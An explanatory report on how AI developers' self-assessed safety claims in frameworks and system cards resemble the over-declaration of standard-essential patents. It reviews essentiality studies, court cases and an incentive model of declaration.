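# AI developers' self-declared safety claims and the lessons of patent over-declaration

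## What do patent owners and AI developers declare about themselves?

A technical standard, such as Wi-Fi or 5G, is a published specification that lets equipment from different makers work together. The companies that send engineers to write a standard usually patent what those engineers invent, so much of the technology in a standard is patented. A *standard-essential patent* is one that anyone following the standard must infringe, and its owner can ask the makers of conforming products for a royalty. Information about which patents are essential comes mainly from their owners, who each submit a *declaration* to the standards body stating that a patent they own is, or may become, essential. The standards body publishes these declarations without checking them.

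Developers of large AI models also report on themselves. They test their own models, judge whether the models are dangerous and whether the protections around them work, and publish their conclusions. Such a *self-assessment* can determine whether a model goes on sale. Patent declarations have a longer record, and researchers who checked samples of them concluded that many of the patents, often most, were not essential. Declaring such patents is called *over-declaration*.

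### An invented patent, from the meeting room to the licence

Suppose an invented company, Halden Radio, has applied for a patent on a way to save a phone's battery. A phone waiting for a message has to wake at intervals to listen. In Halden's method, the base station sends a very short signal just before a real message, and a phone that does not hear the signal goes back to sleep. Halden sends an engineer to propose the method at a meeting of 3GPP, the joint venture of seven standards bodies that writes the 5G standard.

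At every such meeting the chair reads out the fixed text in 3GPP's *Call for IPR (Meetings)*. ("IPR" means intellectual property right, here mostly patents and patent applications.) The chair reminds delegates of their duty to declare and invites them to investigate whether their organisation, or any other, owns rights that are likely to become essential to the work. Halden belongs to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which helped to found 3GPP and receives most of the declarations for 3GPP's standards. Under ETSI's policy (ETSI, 2022), Halden must make "reasonable endeavours" to report essential patents in good time. Since it is proposing a method, it must also point out in good faith any of its patents that might be essential if 3GPP adopts the proposal. Neither duty requires it to search its files.

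The definition of "essential" is strict. In the current edition of its Directives, ETSI (2026) counts a patent as essential when it is impossible "on technical (but not commercial) grounds" to make, sell or use equipment that complies with the standard without infringing the patent. So if a phone could comply by some other method, even at ten times the price, Halden's patent is not essential. Optional features count as part of the standard, though a maker who leaves an option out does not infringe the patents on it.

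Halden then fills in ETSI's form, stating its "present belief" that the patent "may be or may become ESSENTIAL" to a named standard. A firmer statement would be hard to make, because when Halden signs, the patent office may not have granted the patent and 3GPP may not have adopted the method. The form has a space for the part of the standard that the patent covers, but owners often leave it empty. Christian Loyau of ETSI reported in a 2018 talk, *Patents & Standards*, that 97 per cent of some 28,000 disclosures named both a patent and a standard, but only 26 per cent also pointed to a passage in the standard. For the rest, an outsider would have had to search the whole standard for the part the owner had in mind.

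ETSI asks the owner of a declared patent to undertake irrevocably, within three months of being asked, that it will license the patent on *FRAND* (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory) terms. ETSI wants to prevent an industry from building its products around a technology and then finding that it can't get a licence. Declaring a patent that turns out not to be essential does little harm to that aim. Halden promises a licence only "to the extent that" its patent is or becomes essential, so otherwise the promise doesn't apply. JD Supra's legal commentary *Disclosures of Essential Patents to SDOs* (standards development organisations) accordingly describes the forms as over-inclusive by design.

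ETSI enters Halden's declaration in a public database. The database's front page has shown 6,192 declarations from 425 companies, covering 125,322 patent families. A patent family is the set of related filings that protect one invention in different countries. ETSI does not check whether any of the patents are essential, and it warns in its twice-yearly summary that it "cannot confirm, or deny" that they are (ETSI, 2026).

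Suppose the patent office then narrows Halden's claim, so that the granted patent covers only phones that work out the timing of the short signal from their own battery level. In the version of 5G that 3GPP finally adopts, the base station sets the timing, so a phone can comply with 5G without using Halden's patent. Halden's declaration was honest when it was made, but it is now wrong. *Patent Landscaping Studies And Essentiality Checks* (Tsilikas, 2022) lists narrowing at the patent office as one of the ordinary causes of this; a standard can also change during drafting so that it no longer matches the patent, or drop the patented feature in a later release. Halden does not have to correct the record, because ETSI encourages members to update their declarations but does not require it. ETSI adds someone else's opinion about a patent's essentiality only if the owner agrees or ETSI's General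 Assembly decides to add it.

Licensing talks often begin some time after products go on sale. Once 5G products have been in the shops for a while, Halden writes to a small firm that makes electricity meters with 5G modems. ETSI stays out of the talks because it considers licence terms a commercial matter between companies. Halden would usually support its demand with a *claim chart*, which matches each element of a patent claim to a passage of the standard. An accurate chart for this patent would have a gap at the words about battery level, and an experienced radio engineer would notice the gap. But the meter maker may not employ one, and Halden's patent may be one of several hundred in the bundle.

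If the two sides cannot agree, a court may have to settle the question, which can take years. Even a claim upheld in court can be disputed again in a later case. In a 2015 case against Huawei, an English judge found that a patent once owned by Ericsson was valid and essential to the 4G standard, and the Court of Appeal upheld the finding in 2017. When the patent's later owners sued Apple, Apple disputed that the patent was essential and conceded the point only just before the trial in 2021 (Meade, 2021, *Optis Cellular Technology LLC & Ors v Apple Retail UK Ltd*).

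Sources disagree about how much anyone relies on the declaration alone. Tsilikas argues that declarations were never meant to inform negotiations, royalty calculations or policy, and that experienced parties know this. The European Commission reported in 2017, based on what companies in the market told it, that declarations create a "de facto presumption of essentiality" in negotiations, which leaves the licensee to disprove it. The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because Tsilikas describes what declarations are for and how large, well-advised firms treat them, while the Commission was worried about small firms and start-ups. Tsilikas grants that some of these lack the experience to review a claim chart.

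### What an AI developer publishes

AI developers make statements about safety in two main kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A *system card* is a published report of the developer's test results and safety conclusions for a particular model.

The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained *capability thresholds*, levels of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.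 In the version that METR quotes, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI set this threshold itself. It promises not to release a model above the threshold until it has reduced the risk by an amount that OpenAI considers sufficient.

The frameworks began as voluntary documents. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but each developer still sets its own thresholds.

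A system card mixes claims of quite different kinds. Take an invented model, Tern 4, and three sentences from its card.

The first is that Tern 4 solves 81 per cent of the problems in a well-known programming test. This is a *capability claim*. Such claims are usually scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that many developers use, and customers read them as a measure of what they would be buying. In principle, anyone with access to the model and the tasks can rerun the test.

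The second sentence places Tern 4 below the developer's threshold for biological weapons. This is a *risk claim*, and it is harder to support because it concerns the most the model can do in anybody's hands. The evidence is a series of tests in which the model failed to do something dangerous. In a real case, Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. How much a failure proves depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance. If testers prompt a capable model badly, it can fail just as an incapable model would. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks.

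The developer states in the third sentence that its filters block 99 per cent of requests for help with weapons, and that it followed its framework before release. These are *safeguard or compliance claims*. The first concerns how well the protections withstand people who try to get round them, and the 99 per cent figure means little unless readers know who tried and how hard. The second concerns conduct inside the company, which an outsider could check only with the company's records.

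### What the two have in common

A literature search found no earlier comparison of patent declarations with AI developers' claims, so the argument here is this report's own. Two papers make related arguments. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that people affected by AI should be able to scrutinise developers' claims, and warned that people may blindly trust or blindly reject claims they cannot verify. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare AI with consumer products, company accounts and food supply, which all get more rigorous outside scrutiny, and point to the "checkered track record" of industries that assess themselves.

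Patent owners and AI developers know more about their patents and models than their audience does, and they have an interest in what they declare about them. Other people rely on these declarations, although nobody independent routinely checks them.

Bekkers, Tur and colleagues write in *Overcoming inefficiencies in patent licensing* (2022) that a patent owner usually knows its own invention intimately, while a product maker faces dozens of owners with thousands of patents between them. For AI, Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. But a developer can know more than its audience and still not know what its model can do. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), a model's abilities emerge in training rather than being designed one by one, so developers do not know what it can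 do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then". Halden was in a similar position when it signed a form about a patent that the patent office had not yet granted. Some wrong declarations about patents and AI safety will therefore be honest mistakes.

ETSI does not check patent owners' declarations, while AI models get some outside testing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes verifying safety as largely the job of the companies themselves or evaluators they contract. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses its confidential information. An evaluator working on those terms provides a weaker check than the one that members of a *patent pool* accept. A pool is a group of owners who license their essential patents together, usually after an independent assessor has examined each patent.

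Customers, investors, insurers and governments all act on AI developers' safety claims, a wider audience than the licensee who negotiates with a patent owner. Model Republic's newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that the first American state laws on AI safety, in California and New York, build on developers' own evaluations and frameworks. It adds that there was a reasonable case for this, since the developers understood their systems best. But because outsiders know less about the systems, they have difficulty correcting the developers' assessments.

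Patent declarations and AI safety claims differ in two ways. First, an outsider with enough skill and time can check whether a patent is essential without the owner's help, because this is a yes-or-no question about two public texts, the patent and the standard. To test a risk claim properly, an outsider needs access to the model, sometimes in a form that is never released to the public. Second, a safety claim commits its author to more. A patent owner states only that a patent may be essential, whereas a developer that places its model below a threshold has stated a conclusion and usually acted on it.

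### Which way the errors should run

A patent owner that gains from holding essential patents will tend to declare too many. With AI, the expected bias depends on the kind of claim. Developers can be expected to overstate capabilities, because capability claims help sell the model. They have reason to understate risks, because a risk claim can delay a release or make it more expensive. Safeguard and compliance claims help a release go ahead, so developers are likely to overstate how strong the protections were or how faithfully they followed the procedure. These expected biases are inferred from what each party stands to gain. No source found in the search sets them out in this form.

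As a result, a developer can overstate and understate the same ability in a single system card. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, is a selling point when reported as programming ability but a danger when reported as cyberattack ability. The developer has more reason to prompt its model patiently for the first measurement than for the second, so the two results can differ even if no one falsifies either.

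OpenAI has not always understated the danger of its models. It reported that o1-preview and o1-mini had reached its own "medium" risk level for biological threats, and that an early version of its deep research tool, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. One could also suspect developers of overstating danger, since a dangerous model sounds powerful. But general talk of danger commits a developer to little, while a formal finding that a model has crossed a threshold obliges it to add safeguards or wait. The expectation that developers will understate danger therefore applies to formal findings, especially for models that test close to a threshold.

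## How many declared patents turn out not to be essential?

Because patents and standards are both public, outsiders can measure how far patent owners over-declare. Usually, engineers take a sample of declared patents and compare each one with the standard. The share they judge essential is the measured essentiality rate, which can differ from the true rate because the engineers can be wrong. Consultants, academics and the parties to lawsuits have produced such rates for about twenty years. For 4G alone, the overall rates range from 8 to 56 per cent.

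### The measured rates

Goodman and Myers published one of the first counts in 2005. Their experts examined 732 patents declared essential to 3G and judged 157, or 21 per cent, "probably essential", as Baron and Pohlmann (2021) report in *Precision and bias in the assessment of essentiality rates in firms' portfolios*. Bekkers and colleagues note that a company involved in a dispute over the value of patent portfolios sponsored the work, and that other researchers criticised it. The consulting firms Fairfield, iRunway, Cyber Creative and PA Consulting nevertheless took up the approach to count essential 4G patents. Firms of this kind rarely publish their full methods, so it is hard to say why iRunway found 8 per cent essential and Cyber Creative 56 per cent.

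Lawsuits have produced better-documented counts. To set a royalty, a court can start from the total a phone maker should pay for all the patents in a standard, then give each owner a share in proportion to its essential patents. An owner who sues wants the industry-wide count of essential patents to be small, so that its own share is larger, while the phone maker wants the count to be large. Both sides brought counts to *Unwired Planet International Ltd v Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd & Anor*, which the English judge Mr Justice Birss decided in 2017. Unwired Planet had acquired its patents from Ericsson and wanted Huawei to pay for them.

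Huawei relied on a study of 11,384 patent families. The engineers who reviewed them did not know that Huawei was the client. They spent half an hour on each family on average and judged about 35 per cent of those declared to 4G to be essential. Birss found that the method leaned towards finding patents essential. Reviewers rejected a patent only if they saw a clear reason to, and their instructions asked whether the standard "substantially" required all the elements of a claim. Huawei had first used the study in a private arbitration with Ericsson as a rough screen before closer examination, where letting too many patents through did little harm.

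Unwired Planet's expert, Dr Cooper, then spent five to six hours on each of 68 patent families that had passed the screen, 38 of them Samsung's and 30 Huawei's. Unwired Planet argued that the patents Huawei's reviewers had rejected could be treated as non-essential. On that basis, Cooper put the essentiality rate at no more than 16.6 per cent for Samsung and 9.4 per cent for Huawei. The half-hour reviews had given 23.5 and 43.5 per cent, so the longer check lowered both rates and reversed which company had the higher one.

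Some of that fall comes from a narrower definition. Cooper left out patents on optional features, which ETSI counts as part of the standard, and he looked only at inventions first filed before 2009. Huawei's expert also objected that Cooper never checked the patents that reviewers had rejected, so he would have missed any essential ones among them. Birss agreed that this skewed the result, but only slightly, because the reviewers were lenient and would have wrongly rejected few patents.

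The judge, Birss, settled on 800 essential patent families for 4G handsets. Huawei's study implied 1,812 and Unwired Planet's method implied 355, and he thought each was wrong by a factor of about two. Cutting Huawei's overall rate of 35 per cent in the same proportion gives about 15 per cent. But Birss also held that Unwired Planet had been reasonable to assume 28 per cent, which it took from older studies of 2G and 3G, so his findings don't establish a single rate.

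In *TCL v Ericsson*, a California case, the phone maker TCL commissioned a study of 2,600 patents declared essential to the 2G, 3G and 4G standards. Its experts found that 37.3 per cent were essential. According to Baron and Pohlmann, the experts spent only about 20 minutes on each patent, charged about $100 per patent, and knew which side they were working for. Researchers later used their verdicts on 402 of the patents to test software that compares the wording of patents and standards. The experts had judged 166 of those 402 patents essential, or 41 per cent.

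Two studies cover 5G. Baron and Pohlmann used experts' verdicts on a random sample of 960 patent families. IPlytics, the patent-data firm that Pohlmann founded, had paid for those verdicts. PA Consulting's *5G Standard Essential Patents Transparency* (2025) is more recent and draws on a much larger pool of declarations. The firm's engineers reviewed samples from each of the 40 largest patent owners, at the firm's own expense. PA Consulting sells the exact rates and says in the free edition only that the overall essentiality rate has risen with each generation since 3G but remains below 50 per cent.

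The table sets these counts side by side. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Study | Standard | Who checked, and for whom | Sample | Time per patent or family | Found essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman and Myers, 2005 | 3G | Independent experts, for a company in a dispute | 732 patents | – | 21.4% |
| Fairfield, 2010 | 4G | Consulting firm | 210 families | – | 50% |
| iRunway, 2012 | 4G | Consulting firm | – | – | 8.2% |
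| Cyber Creative, 2013 | 4G | Consulting firm | 2,129 patents | – | 56.0% |
| PA Consulting's earlier study | 4G | Consulting firm | 3,917 US patents | – | 35.2% |
| Huawei's study | 4G (part of a wider study) | Engineers unaware of the client, for Huawei | 11,384 families in the whole study | 30 minutes | 34.1–35.8% |
| Cooper | 4G | Expert witness, for Unwired Planet | 68 families that had passed Huawei's screen | 5–6 hours | At most 16.6% (Samsung) and 9.4% (Huawei) |
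| TCL's study | 2G, 3G, 4G | Consultants, for TCL | 2,600 patents | 20 minutes | 37.3% |
| Baron and Pohlmann, 2021 | 5G | Outside experts, for IPlytics | 960 families | – | 12.4% in full, 43.6% including partial matches |
| PA Consulting, 2025 | 5G | Its own engineers, at its own expense | Samples from each large owner | – | Below 50% |

Bekkers and colleagues report essentiality rates from the *Unwired Planet* judgment as *over-declaration* rates. They give a range of 8 to 58 per cent, and up to 82 per cent for single owners. In the judgment, iRunway found 8.2 per cent of patents essential, which leaves almost 92 per cent non-essential. The highest overall rate in the passage they cite is 56.0 per cent, and 58 does not appear there. The 82 per cent is Sharp's essentiality rate, the highest in Huawei's study, where reviewers judged 65 of its 79 declared families essential.

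Read correctly, the 4G studies listed in the judgment put over-declaration between 44 and 92 per cent. The maximum for a single owner hardly changes, but only by coincidence. Google had the highest rate in the same study, where 81 per cent of its declared patents were found not to be essential.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree even more about what share of a standard's essential patents one company owns. Mallinson's *Essentiality checks might foster SEP licensing, but they won't stop over-declarations* (2022) compared published studies of 4G standard-essential patents (SEPs). Their estimates of Nokia's share ranged from 2.3 to 54 per cent, Huawei's from 2.9 to 23 per cent, and LG's from 0.6 to 17 per cent. Because each figure is a share of all essential 4G patents, it depends on how the study treats every owner's patents. If royalties were proportional to these estimates, Nokia's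 could vary by a factor of 23 depending on the study chosen. The 5G studies are no closer together, and Charles River Associates' *A critical review of 5G SEP studies* (2022) describes a "remarkable extent of disagreement" between them.

The estimated share of essential patents can depend more on how strictly reviewers read them than on anything else. Baron and Pohlmann's experts sorted patents into four groups. They called a patent "fully mapped" if they found every element of the claim in the standard, and 12.4 per cent qualified. Another 31.2 per cent were partial matches or "edge cases", with an element or two missing or open to interpretation. Halden's patent from the earlier example, with its battery-level condition, would be a partial match. It is not essential, but a reviewer in a hurry might well pass it. Counting this middle group as essential raises the rate from 12.4 to 43.6 per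 cent. By comparison, the sample of 960 families gives the lower figure a margin of error of only about two percentage points either way.

The experts also checked whether owners had named the right parts of the standard. 5G consists of many documents called technical specifications, and owners had linked each patent to 3.3 of them on average. The experts confirmed fewer than 18 per cent of these links. They also matched some patents to specifications the owner had not named, so a declaration can be wrong in its details even when the patent is essential.

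Studies also differ in what they count. Some cover only phones, while others also cover network equipment. Some count individual patents and others count families, and one family can contain both essential and non-essential patents. Fairfield counted a family as essential if at least one patent in it passed, which can only raise the rate compared with checking a single member. Timing also affects the results. By April 2025, according to PA Consulting, owners had declared about 137,400 families to ETSI, but only 62,276 of them, or 45 per cent, included a patent granted in any of the six largest patent jurisdictions. A study limited to granted patents therefore leaves out more than half of the declarations.

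Two reviewers of the same patent often disagree about whether it is essential. Mallinson, who testified for Ericsson against TCL, compared the verdicts of two of TCL's experts on patents that both had assessed. They agreed on 73 per cent. If one had tossed a coin, they would have agreed on about half. Mallinson was an opposing witness and has long argued against counting patents, but the comparison is simple and the two experts had no reason to contradict each other. Many published studies allow less than an hour per patent, but in *Unwired Planet* some disagreements between the experts remained after much longer study. Birss attributed them to cases on which "reasonable people can differ".

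The sponsor's interest is harder to separate from these other causes. In the two lawsuits, each count favoured the party that presented it. The phone makers, Huawei and TCL, produced high essentiality rates and so a large total, while Unwired Planet produced a low total. Yet Huawei's reviewers did not know whom they were working for, and Birss accepted that they had applied a consistent approach. The bias came from the instruction to pass doubtful patents and from the average review time of half an hour, so a party can get a favourable number from honest reviewers by choosing the rules they work under. Birss said it would be "fanciful" to think Unwired Planet had designed its method entirely objectively, but he still found most of it reasonable.

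### Differences between owners

Huawei's study gave separate 4G rates for sixteen companies, ranging from 18.6 per cent for Google to 82.3 per cent for Sharp. Thirteen of the sixteen were between 22 and 50 per cent. Lenient reviewing probably raised most of these figures, but the reviewers applied the same approach to every company, so leniency does not easily explain a gap of more than sixty points. Small numbers explain a little of the gap, since Sharp had declared only 79 families and each verdict moved its rate by more than a percentage point.

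PA Consulting reports the same pattern for 5G. It found that the share of declared patents that are essential varies widely among the 25 largest owners, and that some companies with many declared patents hold fewer essential ones than companies that declared fewer. In *Unwired Planet*, Cooper saw no reason in principle to expect large differences between companies. Birss concluded from the evidence that the differences can be considerable, but he found nothing systematic about them.

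This limits how useful an average is to a licensee. If a study finds that a third of all declared patents are essential, a licensee who applies that figure to every portfolio will overestimate the number of essential patents in Google's and underestimate the number in Sharp's. Applying the average to everyone also rewards the owners who over-declare most, since each extra declaration counts as a third of an essential patent whether or not the patent is essential.

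### Declared patents in court

Courts examine far fewer patents than studies do, but they examine each one much more closely. The patents they rule on are also unrepresentative, because an owner with hundreds of declared patents can choose which few to sue on and would probably choose the strongest.

Baron and Pohlmann cite research by Mark Lemley and Timothy Simcoe on what happens when owners take declared patents to court. Many of the patents turned out not to be essential, including some from owners with very large portfolios, who surely held others that were. Baron and Pohlmann infer that owners do not know which of their patents are essential. If they are right, asking owners to submit only their best patents for checking would remove fewer non-essential ones than one might hope.

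The court results may also reflect which disputes reach a verdict. When a patent is plainly essential, the product maker has good reason to settle before trial, so doubtful patents will be overrepresented in verdicts. An owner may also take a risk on essentiality and sue on a patent because it is likely to survive a validity challenge or because it covers a valuable feature. Court results therefore cannot be used to estimate the essentiality rate of declared patents in general. They do show that a patent can fail on essentiality even after its owner has picked it from a large portfolio and paid to defend it.

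### The average, and the European Parliament's 85 per cent

Several groups have given a single range for the share of declared patents that are essential. An expert group advising the European Commission concluded in 2021 that an average "somewhere between 25% and 40% seems realistic", with large differences between standards and portfolios. It based this judgement on existing studies, most of which had used quick checks. Mallinson thinks the true averages for 4G and 5G are lower, because imperfect checks tend to inflate a low rate. The economists Gaessler and Harhoff (2022) gave a wider range of 20% to 50% in a conference talk.

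The European Parliament has used a much starker figure. When its Legal Affairs Committee voted in January 2024 for new rules that included an official essentiality test, the Parliament's press release described almost 85 per cent of 5G's "standard essential patents" as non-essential. Standard essential patents are essential by definition, so the figure must refer to declared patents. Mallinson quotes the sentence in *Fool's errand with fallacies in administrative essentiality checking* and agrees that some studies find essentiality rates of 15 per cent or less, but does not identify a study behind the Parliament's number.

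The press release's figure of 85 per cent for non-essential patents is close to Baron and Pohlmann's strict count, in which 87.6 per cent of their 5G sample was not fully mapped. But their experts rejected only 56.4 per cent outright, so someone who wanted a less alarming figure could cite the same sample. The expert group's range implies a non-essential share of 60 to 75 per cent. The 85 per cent estimate is therefore defensible on a strict reading of essentiality, but the press release presented it as an established fact.

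Judges have been reluctant to treat any such count as established. Mallinson reports that in an English court dispute between Optis and Apple over licence terms, Mr Justice Smith accepted that PA Consulting had tried to be careful but declined to use its results because nobody knew how large the errors were. More counting by the same methods would not solve this, because there is no list of truly essential patents to check the results against. Studies can only be compared with one another or with a slower check of the same patents.

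Over-declaration is common by any of these counts. Even Cyber Creative, which reported the highest overall rate, found only 56 per cent of the patents essential, and most of the other studies rejected a clear majority. Rates for individual owners differ so much that an average is a poor guide to any one portfolio. The overall rate is not known precisely, and the strict and lenient counts of a single 5G sample are more than thirty percentage points apart. If a licensee knows only that a company has declared a patent, the chance that it is essential could be anything from about one in ten to slightly better than even.

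## Why do patent owners declare too many patents?

Even honest owners can over-declare on this scale, because when they are unsure about a patent, leaving it out is much riskier than declaring it. If an owner doesn't declare a patent that proves essential, a court may stop it from ever enforcing that patent. An owner loses almost nothing by declaring a patent that proves irrelevant, and the longer list may help it in licensing talks.

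### What silence can cost

In a *patent ambush*, a company helps to write a standard, keeps quiet about its patents, and demands high royalties once the industry can no longer abandon the standard. In 1996 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the computer maker Dell to stop enforcing a patent that the agency said Dell had hidden from a standards body. American judges have called this remedy the "atomic bomb" of patent law (Akins, 2020, *Overdeclaration of Standard-Essential Patents*).

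The best-known case concerns Rambus, which designs computer memory. Rambus allegedly amended its pending patent applications to cover a memory standard under discussion at JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, without telling JEDEC about them. The FTC found that Rambus had deliberately deceived JEDEC, which could otherwise have designed around the patents or obtained a FRAND promise. An appeals court overturned the decision in 2008, holding that even deceptive silence is not anticompetitive merely because it lets a company charge more. The European Commission instead examined Rambus's royalties, and Rambus settled in 2009 by agreeing to license on set terms, partly free of charge. Rambus avoided a final ruling against it on both continents, but only after long proceedings. Cohen (2025), in *Disclosures and Enforceability of Standard-Essential Patents*, argues that the risk of such a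 case leads companies to declare patents when in doubt.

*Core Wireless v Apple* increased the legal risk for owners who merely declared their patents late. The case concerned former Nokia patents on an optional feature of 2G. Nokia had declared them four years after the standard's release. In 2018 the US appeals court for patent cases held that an owner who breaches a duty to disclose may lose the right to enforce its patent. This doctrine is called *implied waiver*, because the owner's conduct gives others reason to think it has given up its rights. The appeals court required proof that the owner had gained an unfair benefit or had behaved egregiously. A lower court then held a patent unenforceable because late disclosure could "potentially" have brought an unfair benefit, and the parties dropped the appeal.

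Cohen thinks the appeals court misread ETSI's policy, partly because only Apple's expert had testified about it. Dutch and English courts have refused to make patents unenforceable for late declaration, and a Texas court rejected the same defence when Apple used it against Optis. But in 2022 a judge at the US International Trade Commission accepted the defence against three patents that Philips had left undeclared for more than six years. The Commission itself took no position. The risk of losing a patent this way is therefore mainly in the United States, and is uncertain even there. But an owner that wants royalties from phone makers can hardly ignore the United States, and a small chance of losing a whole patent can outweigh the paperwork of declaring it.

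### What a needless declaration costs and earns

Declaring too many patents carries no comparable danger. Bekkers, Catalini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disclosure rules and declared essential patents* that owners face no penalty for listing patents only vaguely related to a standard. The form costs little per patent, since the average list ETSI receives names 39 patents or applications. Checking which patents belong on the list would cost much more. Akins cites an estimate that patent pools spend $10,000 to $15,000 to verify one patent. At that price, an owner with 300 candidates would spend at least $3 million to learn which ones to leave off.

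A longer list can also bring in money. There is no agreed method for valuing individual patents, so, as Baron and Pohlmann explain, people setting licence terms often count them instead. Suppose companies have declared 1,000 patents to a standard, and one company, Halden, owns 100 of them. A phone maker pays $10 per phone to license them all, and the owners divide the money by number of patents, so Halden receives $1. If Halden declares another 50, its share rises to 14.3 per cent, or $1.43, and the extra 43 cents comes from the other owners. They can win the money back by lengthening their own lists. If every owner ends up declaring 50 per cent more patents than it started with, the shares return to their original levels and the database holds 500 more patents.

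In *Unwired Planet*, Mr Justice Birss held that counting patents is "inevitable" in assessing a FRAND rate, according to The IPKat (2017), a blog on intellectual property, though he tried to remove the non-essential patents from his count. Removing them reduces the reward for over-declaring, but a hurried review may still miss a weak patent, and many licensing talks never reach a court.

A declaration can also help an owner sell a patent. Besen's *Looking for FRAND* quotes the patent firm RPX as saying that sellers often advertise patents as essential to support a high price. In the United States, a declaration can help to show that another member of the standards body knew about the patent, which the owner must prove to claim extra damages for wilful infringement. Akins notes that knowledge alone is unlikely to be enough, because the Supreme Court reserves those damages for egregious misconduct.

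### Honest mistakes

Standards bodies ask patent owners to declare early, and some declarations, like Halden's, turn out to be wrong through no fault of the owner. According to *Treatment of utility models as standards essential patents*, a declaration is often a "best guess".

Early declaration explains less of the error than one might expect, because most 4G declarations were not early. Cohen cites a 2021 analysis by Gustav Brismark, who compared declaration dates with the date 3GPP froze each release, or edition, of the standard. Across seven releases of 4G, 89 to 99 per cent of declarations came after the freeze. Those owners could read the finished text instead of guessing what 3GPP would adopt, though they could not always be certain, because their patents might still have been pending.

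Owners have declared patents earlier for 5G. For one of its releases, only 40 per cent of declarations came after the freeze. Kidon IP's *Disclosures And Enforceability Of Standard-Essential Patents (Part 6 of 7)* argues that *Core Wireless* encouraged owners to declare earlier and more broadly, which made the declarations less accurate. The 5G figures fit that account, but they probably overstate the change because they come from a 2021 count, which could not include later declarations.

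### A small model of the decision

One inequality can hold all of these incentives. Let *p* be the owner's estimate of the probability that a patent is essential. Let *L* be the expected loss from staying silent if the patent is essential, *g* the gain from having one more patent on the list whether or not it is essential, and *c* the cost of declaring it. The owner does better by declaring when

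*p* × *L* + *g* > *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an essential patent would earn $200,000 in royalties, and that an owner who doesn't declare it has a one-in-four chance of losing them. The expected loss from not declaring, *L*, is then $50,000. Declaring costs $500 in staff time. Assume for now that a longer list earns nothing, so *g* is zero. The owner should declare whenever *p*, the chance that the patent is essential, is above 500/50,000, or 1 per cent.

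A patent with a 5 per cent chance of being essential easily passes that test, because declaring it costs $500 and avoids an expected loss of $2,500. The owner will be wrong about 19 out of 20 such patents, but can still truthfully sign ETSI's cautiously worded form each time.

Caution alone can therefore produce a low essentiality rate. An owner might have 100 patents that are each 90 per cent likely to be essential, 100 that are 50 per cent likely and 300 that are 5 per cent likely. If it declares all 500, it can expect 90 + 50 + 15 = 155 of them to be essential, or 31 per cent. That is within the range that the European Commission's expert group thought realistic, even though this owner gains nothing from declaring more patents.

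If each extra patent on the list brings in $1,000, *g* is larger than *c*, so declaring pays even when *p* is zero. The owner's only reason to stop is the duty to act in good faith.

A charge for false declarations changes the calculation. If an independent assessor checks every declaration and the owner pays a charge *F* for each one that fails, declaring pays when

*p* × *L* + *g* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

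and the cut-off for *p* is (*c* + *F* − *g*) / (*L* + *F*). With a charge of $5,000 and no gain from a longer list, the cut-off rises from 1 to 10 per cent. The owner now leaves out the patent with a 5 per cent chance, since declaring it would cost $500 plus an expected $4,750 in charges. It declares only 200 of its 500 patents and can expect 140 of those, or 70 per cent, to be essential.

If the assessor checks only one declaration in ten, the expected charge falls to a tenth and the cut-off drops to about 2 per cent. The charge would have to rise to $50,000 to restore the original cut-off.

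| Charge for a false declaration | Declarations checked | Gain from a longer list | Cut-off for *p* | Declare at *p* = 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $0 | 1% | Yes |
| None | None | $1,000 | No cut-off | Yes |
| $5,000 | All | $0 | 10% | No |
| $5,000 | All | $1,000 | 8.2% | No |
| $5,000 | One in ten | $0 | 2% | Yes |
| $50,000 | One in ten | $0 | 10% | No |

The charge also has a drawback, because about 15 of the 300 patents that the owner now leaves out are essential, and the owner may not have promised to license them. ETSI collects declarations to avoid this. The charge wouldn't persuade the owner to investigate thoroughly either. With these numbers and a $5,000 charge on every failure, knowing for certain whether a patent is essential is never worth more than about $5,000 to the owner, which is half the lowest price in Akins's estimate.

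Checking without a charge could make over-declaration worse. Mallinson expects essentiality checks to encourage more spurious declarations. In the model, this could happen if passing a check makes a patent more valuable and assessors sometimes pass patents that are not essential. Owners would then have little to lose by declaring weak patents and could profit from any that passed.

The inequality also applies to other self-declarations. But an AI developer that suspects its model is dangerous may lose more by speaking up than by staying silent, and would then declare too little.

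### How owners respond to disclosure rules

Standards bodies differ in what they ask for, so researchers can study how the rules affect owners. ETSI requires owners to list individual patents. Many other bodies also accept a *blanket disclosure*, in which a company says it believes it owns relevant patents but does not name any. Bekkers and colleagues collected 4,910 declarations from thirteen standards bodies. Blanket disclosures made up 40 to 70 per cent of declarations at most of the bodies that allowed them.

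Economic theory suggests that banning blankets will bring weaker patents onto the list. In *Patent Disclosures and Standard-Setting*, Lerner, Tabakovic and Tirole (2016) predict that firms with lower-quality patents will prefer blankets. Bekkers and colleagues modelled the choice between a blanket and a list of specific patents as a trade-off in *Disclosure Rules and Declared Essential Patents* (2017), an earlier version of their paper. A blanket makes it harder for others to design around a patent, but it also makes the patent harder to enforce. If an owner cannot collect royalties on unlisted patents, it will list every relevant patent, including those least likely to remain essential.

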